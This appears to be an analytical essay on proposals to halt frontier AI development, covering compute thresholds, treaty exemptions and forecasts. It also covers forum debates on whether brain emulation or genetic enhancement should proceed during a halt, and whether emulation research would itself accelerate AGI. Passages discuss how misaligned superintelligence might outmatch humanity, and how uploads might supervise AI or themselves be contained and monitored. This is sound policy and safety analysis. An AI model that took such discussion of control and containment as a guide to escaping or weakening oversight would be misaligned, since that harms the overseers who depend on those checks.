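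| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban | More than 2 years | More than 28 hours |

Some well-known models were already above the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. Under the proposal, people could keep using them, but developers could train them only a little further.

Limits on computing alone would not sustain a halt long enough to develop brain emulation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. After ten years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 chip could perform in under five hours. They therefore also want to ban research into better general-purpose training methods. They think such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but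 they see no acceptable alternative, since limiting computing alone would eventually require monitoring home computers.

Neither their main text nor their articles on training and research mention emulation or cognitive enhancement, but the wording would still affect both. They define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which they admit may be too broad. An upload easily fits this definition. They define a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters through a search or learning method. An upload changes its own synapses whenever it learns, so on a literal reading, an uploaded person would break the law after about a day of ordinary life.

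The coalition could solve this with an exemption. Its technical body may authorise activities that its director considers safe, even those above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues give self-driving cars and medical technology as examples. But either the United States or China could veto an exemption for uploads, and might well do so if it thought the other was ahead, since whoever had the first uploads would gain a large skilled workforce.

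Much of the preparatory research could continue. Scher and colleagues would encourage AI for specific applications, which should include software that traces neurons. Work on the functional model is less certain to be allowed. They want the power to extend the ban to other approaches to AI that seem likely to produce superintelligence, and they particularly fear approaches that need much less computing than today's. A good account of how the brain learns might lead to such an approach, so progress in the neuroscience would strengthen the case for restricting it.

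They would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and let the coalition limit chip production. This fits Eckersley and Sandberg's advice that uploads should arrive while computers are slow. But the hardware for one upload would still cost about $300 million throughout the halt, which might therefore produce a few dozen uploads rather than the thousands that some arguments for uploading assume.

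Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. On djbinder's view, that would leave emulation researchers with tools too weak for the functional model. A later halt would leave them with better tools, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to watch how people used existing models as well as whether they trained new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this could become much more difficult or even impossible. If the companies' expectations reported in *Pacing the Frontier* are right, little time is left for the earlier halt.

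Biological enhancement avoids nearly all of these problems. A person with edited genes is not a computational system in the draft agreement's sense, needs no AI chips, and would not require an exemption. The agreement therefore fits the plan in the book's supplement much better than it fits the one in Soares's footnote.

### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The conditions they suggest for lifting the halt include a strong field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

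None of these conditions mentions enhanced people, and they require the judgement that Soares thought officials would find so hard. Officials can observe a consensus among experts, which helps. But Yudkowsky doubts that existing institutions can tell real alignment research from bogus research, and if he is right, ordinary experts could reach a consensus and be wrong. A treaty faithful to his view would also require the experts to be considerably smarter than today's. Scher and colleagues may have had good diplomatic reasons to leave that out, but without it governments could end the halt before anyone had been enhanced.

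The supervised project at the end of the list has led some people to ask how much MIRI's plan differs from slower, controlled development of AI. In one online discussion, a participant compared it with "Plan A", under which governments would bring the race under control and then let AI advance carefully. The participant argued that both plans begin with control over the race and end with superintelligence, since MIRI has often said that never building it would be a catastrophe. The participant also argued that the plans differ only in what people would aim for once they had that control. A second participant thought that if an international body began approving AI development, the world would be following Plan A. The first agreed that the plans differed little, apart from how each might turn out in practice if MIRI's supporters gained political power.

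That fairly describes the beginning and the end, but the years between would be very different. Under Plan A, officials would have to judge a series of increasingly capable systems, which would presumably do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. An AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. Under MIRI's plan, officials would make fewer such judgements and enhanced people would do the research, but it would take much longer.

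The wait might also create a danger. One argument for Plan A in the same discussion was that a smoother rise would be better than pausing for 30 years and then rushing to superintelligence. This is a serious objection to a halt during which chips and methods keep improving, because the first project to restart could advance very quickly. It is a weaker objection to the draft agreement, which would hold back both chips and methods. Developers would resume with roughly the hardware and methods they had when they stopped, unless they had learned better ones from three decades of brain research.

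## Forum proposals: pause first, fund emulation first, or copy people without scanning them

MIRI's staff worked out the halt in detail but said little about how emulation research would proceed during it. On internet forums, writers who want uploads soon tend not to say who would stop AI, or for how long. A few people, mostly in comment threads, have tried to combine a pause with emulation research. They had to consider whether scarce money and people should go to the pause or to the research, which MIRI's footnote doesn't address.

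### Uploads as a safeguard

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that digital people (the author's term for uploads) could make AI safer if they arrived before human-level AI. The author presents this as speculation.

The main reason is that uploads could help supervise AI. Developers can make an AI safer by having people check what it does, but people are slow and expensive. The author expects uploads to be much cheaper to consult, so developers could use human judgement at many more points. Uploads would also share some of an AI's advantages over biological people, such as speed and easy copying, so a misaligned AI would outmatch humanity by less than it would today.

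Two other arguments are less direct. First, companies that can hire uploads have less reason to invest in AI, which might then arrive later. Second, governments would have to deal with fast-thinking uploaded criminals who copy themselves onto other people's machines, and with owners who enslave uploads on private servers, so they would probably already be policing large computers when AGI appeared.

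Much of this depends on price. At the $300 million of hardware per upload estimated earlier, a machine that lasted five years would cost $60 million a year before electricity. No developer would consult an upload to save on salaries at that price, and no company would give up on AI to employ one. The argument about policing holds at any price. It is also the closest the post comes to a moratorium, since inspectors enforcing a halt would need similar powers over data centres. But the author expects uploading to lead to those powers, and doesn't propose a halt to give uploading time to develop.

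The author also lists reasons to doubt the plan. One is that the economy would grow much faster in a world full of uploads. If uploads halved AI's share of the economy but tripled the size of the economy, AI developers would have 50% more money than before. Employers would also still want AI, because uploads need rest and raise ethical problems that software built for the job might not.

One reader objected that the danger of cruelty outweighed everything else, because a sadist with a stolen upload could run many copies in extreme pain. The reader would support any promising, non-confrontational effort to slow emulation research. The post's author replied that the post was only about whether uploads should come before or after AGI, and that the threat would push governments to watch computing more closely. The same reader warned that early uploads could be less trustworthy than biological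 people because of copying errors and their strange surroundings. The author accepted that they might be less predictable but thought they would still be far closer to human values than an AI.

The hardest objection to answer was that uploads are a long way off and AGI might not be. The author agreed that aiming for uploads is a bad plan if AGI is close, but did not know how close it would have to be. Eth's 2017 paper also favoured emulation first, but in a comment on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, Eth put the chance that emulation arrives before every other kind of AGI at around 3%, mostly in futures where AGI comes late. Emulation researchers would have to check that each part of their model behaves correctly, and finish before anyone else used the same knowledge to build a brain-inspired AGI.

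### A Manhattan Project for brains

*Rationalist Should Win. Not Dying with Dignity and Funding WBE* is a more urgent version of the same idea. It responds to a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky treated the alignment problem as close to hopeless. It argues that people are already working general intelligences, so engineers could copy one, treat the copy as a black box and run it at ten times human speed. Its author was dismayed that people who feared AI, and who said they had more money than ideas, were spending nothing on this.

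The author answers the objection that emulation is too far off by citing the atomic bomb. Scientists went from the theory of fission to a working weapon in less than eight years, and most of the research took four. The project cost about $30 billion in today's money, but about 90% of that went on building plants and producing fissile material, an expense emulation would not have. The author thinks emulation resembles the bomb because scientists know it is possible and know what success looks like. The project could be kept secret if the research might help AI developers.

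Money would help less than the comparison implies. By the Berkeley workshop's estimates, $30 billion is several times what a scanned human emulation would cost, and the limiting factor is time. Success is also harder to recognise than an explosion, because an upload's character is hard to test.

One reader thought the difficulty was exaggerated. As a schoolchild, this reader had written a simple simulator of charged particles that showed real physical effects nobody had programmed in, and accurately simulated neurons might produce a mind in the same way. Another reader replied that scientists already model neurons well and that this has not been nearly enough. The failure to emulate the roundworm supports the second reader, although it may only show that the models leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn.

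Other replies discussed the author's claim that humans are generally aligned with human values. A critic pointed out that most people have very little power, and that the record of those with a great deal, such as Stalin and Mao, is discouraging. The author and another reader answered that such rulers could not act freely because they had to reward and threaten soldiers, officials and rivals to stay in office, and that an upload working in a basement with a few brilliant friends would not have to do this.

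The critic's side then distinguished three possibilities that matter for any plan to choose whom to copy. Power might corrupt people, it might reveal what they were like all along, or only corrupt people might obtain it. In the last case, a project that picks its own volunteers avoids the problem. In the other two, a volunteer's kind and modest life before the scan is weak evidence of how they would behave with power, because nobody has seen them have it.

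One commenter would have preferred even Hitler as supreme ruler to a typical unaligned AGI, since humans would probably still exist under him. That is a reason to prefer uploads to AGI, but not to a halt. The post does not discuss a halt, and presents a crash programme as a last resort for a side that is losing. A reader also objected to this, because many alignment researchers expect to succeed, and people who wrongly think they are doomed will take risks they should not.

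### Where the next dollar should go

The exchange under MIRI's 2024 update started from the assumption that a pause is worth having. Will Aldred, a forum writer from Cambridge, had read Soares's footnote proposing emulation and asked how MIRI would divide extra effort between pushing for a halt and speeding up uploading. Aldred did not think it obvious that the halt should come first, at least for the AI safety community as a whole.

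Aldred saw two possible reasons to devote all effort to the pause. Uploading may be hopeless before AGI arrives, and the last models built before a pause might help so much with uploading research that earlier work would matter little. Aldred did not think either reason settled the matter. If later models are that useful, people should ask when to pause, because pausing later gives researchers better tools but raises the risk of pausing too late. They should also ask whether developers could make AI superhuman in neuroscience alone, without making it dangerous in other areas.

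Aldred's other answer was that a research field takes time to build. If people start now, trained researchers will be ready when a pause begins, and its first years won't be spent recruiting. Aldred noted that this matters only if the pause is limited or fragile, and tentatively thought it would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the length of the pause. Suppose 500 people work on emulation, and the field can double every three years until it reaches 5,000. It either starts growing when the pause begins, or starts three years earlier and has 1,000 people when the pause begins. The table gives the work done during the pause in each case.

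| Length of pause | Growth starts with the pause | Growth starts three years earlier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20,000 person-years | 32,000 person-years | 65% |
| 40 years | 170,000 person-years | 182,000 person-years | 8% |

Aldred's argument is strong if the pause is short. But a ten-year pause is probably too short to produce uploads, even with the head start, unless AI does much of the work. Emulation seems to need a long pause, in which the head start would help little. The head start helps most in a pause of intermediate length, when emulation would only just be finished in time, or when nobody can predict how long the pause will last.

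If emulation research starts before the pause, AI companies are free to use its findings, a risk Aldred did not raise. A funder could reduce this risk by training people and building microscopes first, and leaving the study of how neurons learn until a halt covers neuromorphic AI. Scanning capacity takes years to build in any case.

MIRI's defenders could also point out that uploading is especially vulnerable to a pause ending early. In another discussion, a critic argued that focusing on uploading postpones progress on alignment until an upload can solve the whole problem, with no partial solutions along the way. If a pause intended to last twenty years collapsed after eight, alignment researchers would have eight years of results to use, while emulation researchers might have only a good emulation of a mouse brain.

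The commenter who had called uploading many decades away added that breeding smarter people by embryo selection might take a century or two, and that they would still think a million times more slowly than machines. That speed gap would matter in a race against machines, but MIRI's plan does not involve one. Others disputed the timescale. In a separate thread about MIRI's plans, one reader said that geneticists already know enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, and another asked why MIRI did not fund such work itself. Someone else asked the same about uploading, since technology leaders who reject MIRI's view of AI might happily pay for it.

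### What the forecasters think

Aldred supported the question with two forecasts that together looked grim. The first came from Aldred's own question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community gave a 1% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI. In October 2026 the figure was 0.5%, from 92 forecasters. On a separate Metaculus question, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI.

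The forecasters were not asked to assume a moratorium, so their forecast is little evidence of what would happen under one. Someone who expects no halt should put the chance of uploading coming first near zero, but could still think it likely under a forty-year ban.

Aldred's later question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), is more informative. The forecast was 1% in November 2025 and had risen to 4.5%, from 85 forecasters, by October 2026. The forecasters doubt that uploads will exist even after five years with AGI available to do the research. If they are right, a pause just before AGI would probably have to last well over five years to produce uploads, because even the best tools available then would be weaker than AGI. The forecasters may also be assuming that hardly anyone would bother with uploads once AGI existed, in which case the forecast would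 be weaker evidence of what a determined project could do.

The second forecast came from *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a play-money market that Yudkowsky had set up, where traders assume that things go well and bet on the reason. When Aldred wrote, the leading answer was that humanity coordinates to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop intelligence augmentation, uploading or something similar. Aldred concluded that traders saw uploading as the most likely route to a good future, while forecasters expected AGI to arrive first. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the leading answer already includes a worldwide halt and covers genetic enhancement as well as uploading.

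That answer has since lost its lead. It stood at 1.3% in December 2025 and at 3% in February 2026, when the market, hosted on Manifold, had 593 traders. A neighbouring answer, in which humanity delays AI and solves alignment through hard work, stood at 6% on both dates. Traders thus gave better odds to using a delay for alignment work than to using it to make people smarter.

Neither figure deserves much weight. Between the same two dates, the market's probability that an unaligned AGI happens to want a good universe fell from 33% to 1.3%, with no obvious real-world cause. One trader reported moving that answer from 1% to 8% alone, and another pointed out that nobody can collect winnings if everyone is dead. Still, the market suggests that enthusiasm for the halt-and-enhance plan was stronger in early 2024 than it is now.

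### One person with too much power

Another commenter objected that Aldred was taking the safety of uploads for granted. The commenter argued that people are fairly safe today because no one person has much more power than everyone else. If a person were made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, even the nicest could destroy humanity by accident, for instance in a physics experiment that goes wrong. They might also grow bored with slow biological people and decide, after long thought, that everyone would be better off in a hive mind.

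Another participant replied that a project could upload many people with a range of values and temperaments, rather than just one, and enhance them all slowly so that none gets far ahead of the rest. This participant also argued that a mind with vastly better judgement should make far fewer catastrophic mistakes. The objector still objected that the uploads would be smarter than their supervisors, might get enough computing power to speed themselves up, and would still be fallible because they were human.

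The disagreement is partly about how long the uploads run. Suppose an upload has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe by mistake in each year it experiences. Over *N* such years, the chance of avoiding one is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

For this to stay above 90% over a million years, *p* must be below about one in ten million, and no human institution has shown anything like that reliability. But an upload that works on alignment for ten calendar years at a hundred times human speed experiences only a thousand years, so *p* could be as high as one in ten thousand. The objection is much stronger against uploads who rule indefinitely than against uploads who do a job and then slow down.

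By the same formula, a hundred uploads that each work for a thousand years have a hundred times as many chances to go wrong as one does. If any one of them can cause a catastrophe alone, the limit on *p* falls to one in a million, and the group is more dangerous than a single upload. Having more uploads helps only if the others can notice one's mistake and stop it, so the proposal to enhance them slowly and together matters more than the proposal to upload many. Someone would have to enforce the slow, joint enhancement, and the first upload to cheat would gain the most.

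Aldred ended up ranking a moratorium above uploads, and uploads above superintelligence built with machine learning, but wanted research on uploading alongside the push for a moratorium. The objector accepted this order but thought the moratorium was far better than the other two, and wanted it to last indefinitely or until there was a global consensus to accept the remaining risk. The other participant argued that anyone who thinks even carefully enhanced humans would fail should also expect alignment to fail, so a temporary pause would only delay the disaster.

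One reader took that thought further and proposed that humanity accept its biological limits and do without both AI and uploading. A commenter replied that there are many options between recklessness and stagnation, since people could still work on longevity or space under a ban on AGI. The first reader expected such progress to take many decades without AI, and thought the ban would need the support of a less individualistic, less impatient culture. MIRI's leaders hope that enhanced people would make the wait easier to bear, but under this reader's plan only the change in culture could do that.

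In the separate thread about MIRI's plans, a critic questioned whether uploads would still have an advantage over AI once a project had built enough safeguards to contain them. If enhanced uploads need committees, error checks and constant monitoring, the critic argued, engineers might as well apply the same checks to an AI made of separate, isolated parts, which would be easier to inspect than a tangled brain. Someone replied that people can identify with uploads in a way they cannot with an AI. A better reply is that safeguards sometimes fail, and then it matters what the contained mind wants. The critic's point still counts against heavily modified uploads, because their wishes may no longer resemble any human's.

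### Growing a brain in a computer

All these writers assumed that somebody would scan a brain. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (2025) proposes skipping the scan and simulating how a brain develops from the embryo onward. Its author calls the idea very speculative and claims no expertise.

The argument starts from learning. A useful upload has to form new memories, so its model has to include the way neurons grow and prune connections in adulthood. The author reasons that a model able to do this might not need much more to simulate development from the beginning, and then the brain would wire itself. The work would go in stages:

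1. Simulate the chemistry of proteins, and adjust the simulation until it matches laboratory measurements.
2. Train an AI model to reproduce the simulation's results at much lower cost.
3. Use many of these protein models to simulate organelles, the working parts inside a cell, and train a cheaper model of those in the same way.
4. Build cells out of organelle models, including neurons that send signals, move, grow and change with use.
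5. Start from a simulated embryo and let the cells develop into a nervous system, first for a roundworm and eventually for a human.

The training in the second step might make this feasible. Exact quantum calculations become exponentially harder as the number of atoms grows, but AI models can learn to approximate them well. The author cites one that simulated potassium atoms and correctly predicted a new state of matter, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Building from small parts also reduces the data needed, because researchers have to measure the properties of a million identical proteins only once.

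Even if every stage worked, the project would create a new person rather than upload an existing one. A genome holds about 750 megabytes, while the 170 trillion connections of a human brain would need more than 200,000 times as much storage at one byte each, so the genome cannot list them. Growth, chance and experience produce most of those connections, so a simulated embryo would grow into a different person from anyone who shared its genome, much as identical twins are different people. The project would therefore be unable to select an adult with a long record of good conduct, which is most of what makes uploads attractive as a safeguard.

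That new person would also need a childhood. At a hundred times human speed, 25 years of growing up would take three months, but biological parents could not hold a conversation with a child who lived a whole day in under fifteen minutes. At least the first generation would have to grow up at roughly normal speed, with simulated bodies and people to look after them, which would add decades to the moratorium. The author is rightly worried about failures. He or she wants to start with small animals because an unhappy simulated human might be as bad as a misaligned AI.

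The author thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive well before scanless emulation, so the plan works only if efforts to build superintelligence pause for a long time. A short pause might be enough if human-level AGI did the engineering, but the author thinks that is unlikely. Few forum posts are this explicit that emulation depends on a halt, though the author does not say who would impose it or how.

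A reader pointed out that the two halves of the plan conflict, because a general pause on AI would also stop the successors to AlphaFold, which the plan needs. The author agreed that pausing everything would be unwise and said they meant a halt to general-purpose language models above a certain ability, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3. Yudkowsky had been tempted to make a similar exception for AI trained only on biology. The exception works well for the early stages, since a model of protein chemistry doesn't need internet text or the ability to plan. It is less clear that narrow tools would be enough to get from cells to a working brain, and djbinder's view that the functional model needs something close to AGI suggests they would not.

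The reader also doubted that the simulated people would stay human. They could copy and modify themselves, and people who routinely start and delete copies may come to value life differently. The author proposed that they begin unmodified and work as ordinary researchers, with the best of them copied many times. Later they could make one volunteer slightly smarter while the rest watched her, perhaps with a reliable lie detector. When a task was done, they could store the copies for later revival, since storing them takes few resources compared with running them. The reader thought economic pressure would lead people to abandon such rules, as it did when developers connected AI systems to the internet despite earlier hopes of keeping them isolated. The author answered that AI systems and simulated humans would both face that pressure, and that simulated humans would be safer under the same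 amount of it.

### Learning a person by imitation, and waiting for better philosophy

Another way to avoid the scan is to predict what a person would decide without modelling their brain. A forum plan from 2025 treats alignment as uploading with more steps. Its author thinks a person's values may be about as complex as the whole mind, which would mean nobody can write them down or even point an AI at them reliably. Engineers could instead train a model to imitate the person and let that model become the powerful system. Like lo-fi emulation, this requires no map of the brain.

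Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that machine learning often fails in situations unlike its training data, and nobody has data on how a particular person behaves with the resources of a galaxy. The author replied that this kind of generalisation is improving in practice and that theorists are starting to understand it. If the problem could not be solved, the author hoped to make the model's abilities fail at the same point as its values, so that a copy that stopped resembling the person would also stop being competent. This would be very desirable, and the opposite of what Bostrom feared, but the author had only a sketch of the theory and said that progress so far was small.

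Dai also feared that faithful copies of people, given the resources of whole stars, might commit terrible cruelty or waste most of what the future could hold. If the project picked candidates for their skill at philosophy, many people would object that the candidates did not represent them, for instance because far more of the candidates would be atheists. Dai also worried that the first uploads might keep their power. The author was less troubled by waste and thought that good government of the uploads could prevent cruelty, but admitted that humans have a mixed record, with both animal welfare laws and factory farms. The author could not guarantee that the first uploads would share their position, but said that they personally would upload many others next and would not become sole ruler.

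Dai's alternative is to pause AI until researchers clearly understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is going well. They would then build an AI assistant that is extremely good at philosophy and use it to finish solving alignment and related philosophical problems. Dai would attempt this only after a pause of at least several decades, and probably only after enhancing human intelligence. Uploading carefully chosen people seemed somewhat acceptable to Dai but a lot scarier, because power corrupts and reasoning might lead to selfish values.

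Like MIRI's plan, Dai's proposal involves a long halt and smarter people, but it sets a harder condition for ending the halt. Soares worried that officials could not tell when alignment was solved. They would find it even harder to tell when philosophical method was solved, since philosophers have argued about method for more than two thousand years and no experiment settles it. Smarter philosophers might agree more, or they might only argue better for opposing views.

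The imitation proposal treats a long pause with enhancement as appealing but unlikely to be achievable, because computing gets cheaper and governments would have to control more and more of it. The proposal's own plan is meant to work sooner, and it presents that plan as a form of enhancement too. For example, a model running only twenty seconds ahead of its original could warn the person that they were about to take a reasoning step they would soon regret. The research bans that Scher and colleagues want would make a long pause more plausible, but they would also forbid much of the work on general learning methods that the imitation plan depends on.

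## Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes: whether emulation research would itself speed up AI

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that anyone who makes real progress towards uploads will probably help AI developers build AGI first. Salamon and the 2011 workshop had raised the same worry more briefly. Most of the forum writers who want uploads worry instead that the research will be too slow or too expensive. Benson-Tilsen supports the halt to AI proposed in MIRI's footnote but rejects its proposal to pursue emulation.

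Benson-Tilsen posted under the username TsviBT. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning brain-like AGI, mentions in the comments that the post's author co-wrote the paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Benson-Tilsen is one of that paper's five authors. The post probably dates from June or later, since it treats a funding round that became public on 4 June as complete.

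### Why the danger comes before the upload

Benson-Tilsen thinks a true upload would be very helpful, because it could make itself smarter and perhaps stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The uploaded person would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, which is a large risk, but he thinks the risk would probably be worth taking given the danger from AGI.

The harm comes before the first upload. Some parts of the brain are much easier to emulate than others, and researchers can study mice before humans, common cells before rare ones, and changes that take milliseconds before changes that take days. They would therefore spend many years with only partial brain emulations. Benson-Tilsen uses "partial brain emulation" broadly, to include a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as well as the tools and knowledge for making such models. AI developers could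 combine these pieces with their own methods and train the result into something more capable that has no human's values.

He considers it bad to solve anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems, and good to solve nearly all of them. A project is much more likely to end up in the bad range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upload needs ten separate advances and a project has an 80% chance of making each. The chance that it makes all ten is

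0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

In almost all the remaining cases, the project makes some of the parts, which others can then use. Every failure in the example is assumed to be permanent, but another team could return to the missing parts 20 years later. A stalled project therefore does harm mainly through what AI developers do in the meantime.

Benson-Tilsen cites AI safety research as a precedent. He argues that people who worked publicly on the ideas behind AGI sped up AI without solving alignment, while people who avoided those ideas learned too little to solve it. He concedes that AI developers seem to have borrowed little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because brain research has not advanced enough to offer them much. That may be true, but it makes his prediction hard to test until emulation research has already sped up AI.

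One commenter argued that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their systems without any help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that uploads are worth pursuing only if they could do something AI cannot, and that the project would then have to put that ability into a computer at some point, where other people could copy it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants uploads for their intelligence, but a weaker one to someone who wants them for their character. If AI systems were already as clever as people but nobody could trust them, a trustworthy upload of ordinary ability would still be useful, and the research behind it might teach AI developers little. Another commenter, who hopes that uploading will one day revive preserved brains, doubted that the research would do much for either AI or alignment, because AI that isn't based on the brain is advancing so quickly.

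### Ways around the problem

A government could try to keep the project secret until it had an upload, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep a project large enough to succeed from leaking for so many years. People change jobs, and outsiders learn something just from hearing that a method works.

A project could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, but nobody has a scanner that records every atom. With one, researchers could simulate the atoms and, if that failed, disband without publishing anything. Every serious proposal for making emulation practical instead leaves out some details, which requires knowing which ones matter. Even researchers who could copy blindly could copy a small piece of cortex long before they could copy a whole brain.

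Byrnes considers blind copying impractical because it would take too much computing power. He says even the fastest modern computer could not simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* quickly enough to play it. In an older discussion, a commenter who appears to be Byrnes put uploads perhaps a century away and said they could arrive before brain-like AGI only if nobody understood the brain's algorithms. If both claims are right, uploads will not come first unless something stops people from using what they learn about the brain.

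Another idea is to emulate a brain without its ability to learn. Fast thought seems to depend mostly on electrical signals, so researchers might emulate those without ever working out the slow chemistry behind learning, which AI developers would most like to understand. Benson-Tilsen answers that the result might match a person for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and he guesses it would be about as useful as a modern language model.

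One commenter had more hope for short-lived copies, and expected developers to train models on brain recordings, perhaps made with ultrasound, and then divide each question among a large group of copies. Benson-Tilsen asked whether the commenter would give even a 20% chance that groups of copies that each lasted 30 seconds could save the world within five years. He said the answer might change his mind about some emulation research.

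Researchers might instead use machine learning to fill in whatever they cannot measure. Zanichelli and colleagues plan to predict neurons' activity from brain structure, and in support they cite a study of mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse predicted its strength. Benson-Tilsen points out that this recovers only one electrical property and gives no information about how a neuron's genes, shape and connections change over hours and days. He expects researchers to fill that gap by training the emulation until it performs well as a whole.

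Training a model to be useful is much easier than making it work as a human brain does. The finished emulation might resemble its original for half a minute, then slowly diverge from it as its artificial learning rules took over. This would be a problem even if the research stayed completely secret, because the argument for trusting uploads is that they are copies of people, and that argument weakens as more of the model comes from training. If the method leaked, AI developers would also have a working example of how to combine parts of the brain with machine learning.

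Another shortcut is to model one small unit very well, such as a neuron or a narrow column of cortex, and repeat it across the brain. But AI developers would also want a unit that works everywhere in the cortex.

Some readers thought animal brains offered a safer path. One proposed emulating flies, then mice, then small primates, and testing each emulation against real animals. The reader argued that this would produce results much faster than waiting for enhanced children to grow up, and that an emulated mouse would be very unlikely to become a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen worried that other people could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex many times over and train it like any other AI. The reader thought that even a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee's brain would probably be better aligned than one built from language models. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone could use the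 chimpanzee emulation as one component of a system with different goals.

### Flourish

Benson-Tilsen gives Flourish, which develops AI models inspired by the brain, as an example of a company that would use such findings. Citing Wired, Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* that the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described talks at the same valuation, citing unnamed people familiar with them.

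Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped develop Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, to build AI that needs much less electricity. By the company's figures, a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and Flourish hopes to cut that energy use more than tenfold. It plans to study cortical columns in its own laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes. According to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*, Flourish uses connectomics to design AI architectures and is not building new chips.

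Flourish is good evidence that AI developers want this knowledge and will pay for it. Its funding is a hundred times the maximum the Foresight Institute awards in a year across all its AI safety areas. Flourish is not yet evidence that studying the brain makes AI more capable. Deutscher reports that the company expects its breakthrough to take up to five years. Before then, it plans to offer a model that keeps learning on consumer devices. Emulation researchers also need to know how brains keep learning, so a discovery by either group could help the other.

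Benson-Tilsen rejects the argument that an emulation project would do little extra harm if Flourish is likely to find the brain's algorithms anyway. He thinks a talented team attempting what most people consider impossible might get surprisingly far, still fall short of an upload, and leave its results to companies like Flourish. He names Astera Neuro as another group with a plan and funding similar to Flourish's.

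### Emulation research during a halt

Benson-Tilsen lists several ways he could be wrong. AI developers might find partial emulations harder to use than he expects. An emulation of electrical activity alone might be both easy and useful. He also believes "a little bit" that some connectomics does more good than harm.

He accepts that a crash programme could make sense on some views of the strategic situation. He describes a case in which Flourish or another group has already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but has not yet turned them into a catastrophic AI. Emulation researchers would then have little left to reveal and could race to add the human connectome and whatever else was missing. But he finds it hard to imagine that the missing information would be harmless, since it would be enough to produce a powerful upload.

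An enforced moratorium could keep the world in roughly that situation. If it began after Flourish had found its algorithms, the law would stop anyone from building on them while emulation researchers finished their work. An earlier halt would fit the exception less well, because the emulation researchers would probably make the dangerous discovery themselves. Either way, the halt would have to cover neuromorphic AI and last until the uploads were ready, because the knowledge would remain if the halt collapsed.

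A commenter proposed banning AGI research and then funding emulation as the safest next step. Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research is itself AGI research. He expects a long pause to be difficult because people will keep finding more powerful algorithms through theory and small experiments, work that inspectors can hardly track. A legal emulation programme would add to those discoveries, and each one would make the pause harder to enforce.

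How serious this is depends on how much it weakens the halt. Take the 40-year halt discussed earlier, and suppose emulation research raises its yearly risk of collapse from 1% to 2%. The chance that it lasts falls from 67% to 45%. Suppose also that humanity has a 20% chance of surviving if the halt collapses, and a 50% chance if it holds but nobody develops uploads. Without emulation research, the overall chance of survival is

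0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 20% ≈ 40%

With the weaker halt, uploads would have to raise the 50% to about 65% to match this. Someone with high hopes for uploads could reasonably accept that. But if genetically enhanced people could do the same work without weakening the halt, there would be little reason to take the extra risk.

### Byrnes on mapping the brain

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen's main point, and would expect a project to create true human uploads to be harmful. He defends connectomics for another purpose, which he had set out in a 2023 essay. He hopes that a map of the brain's wiring will help explain why people care about one another, and so help to align AGI.

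His argument depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers could use if they understood it. But neuroscientists have already written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped about a cubic millimetre of it in detail. A map of the whole brain would add little about how the cortex learns, since it records the wiring at one moment. It might in principle reveal what an animal knows, but not how the animal works out something new.

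The other part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, produces innate drives. It includes the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and consists of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a specialised job such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study first, though it would not explain compassion by itself.

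Benson-Tilsen is less sure that such a map is safe. He thinks that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier to build, and that the human cortex might contain useful features that the mouse's lacks. But he says he does not know whether mapping alone would help AI developers. He is more confident that a project that ends in an upload would help them, because some part of the research must have produced something powerful before the project finished.

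Byrnes makes the stronger argument about brain mapping, since he can say what a connectome would reveal and what it would leave out. But that argument offers little support to people who want uploads first, because they need a model of how the cortex learns, which is the part Byrnes considers dangerous. The distinction between mapping the brain and modeling how it learns may soon matter to funders. Byrnes had some role in an essay published by the think tank IFP that proposes brain mapping for alignment, and he says a White House document on funding priorities has cited it.

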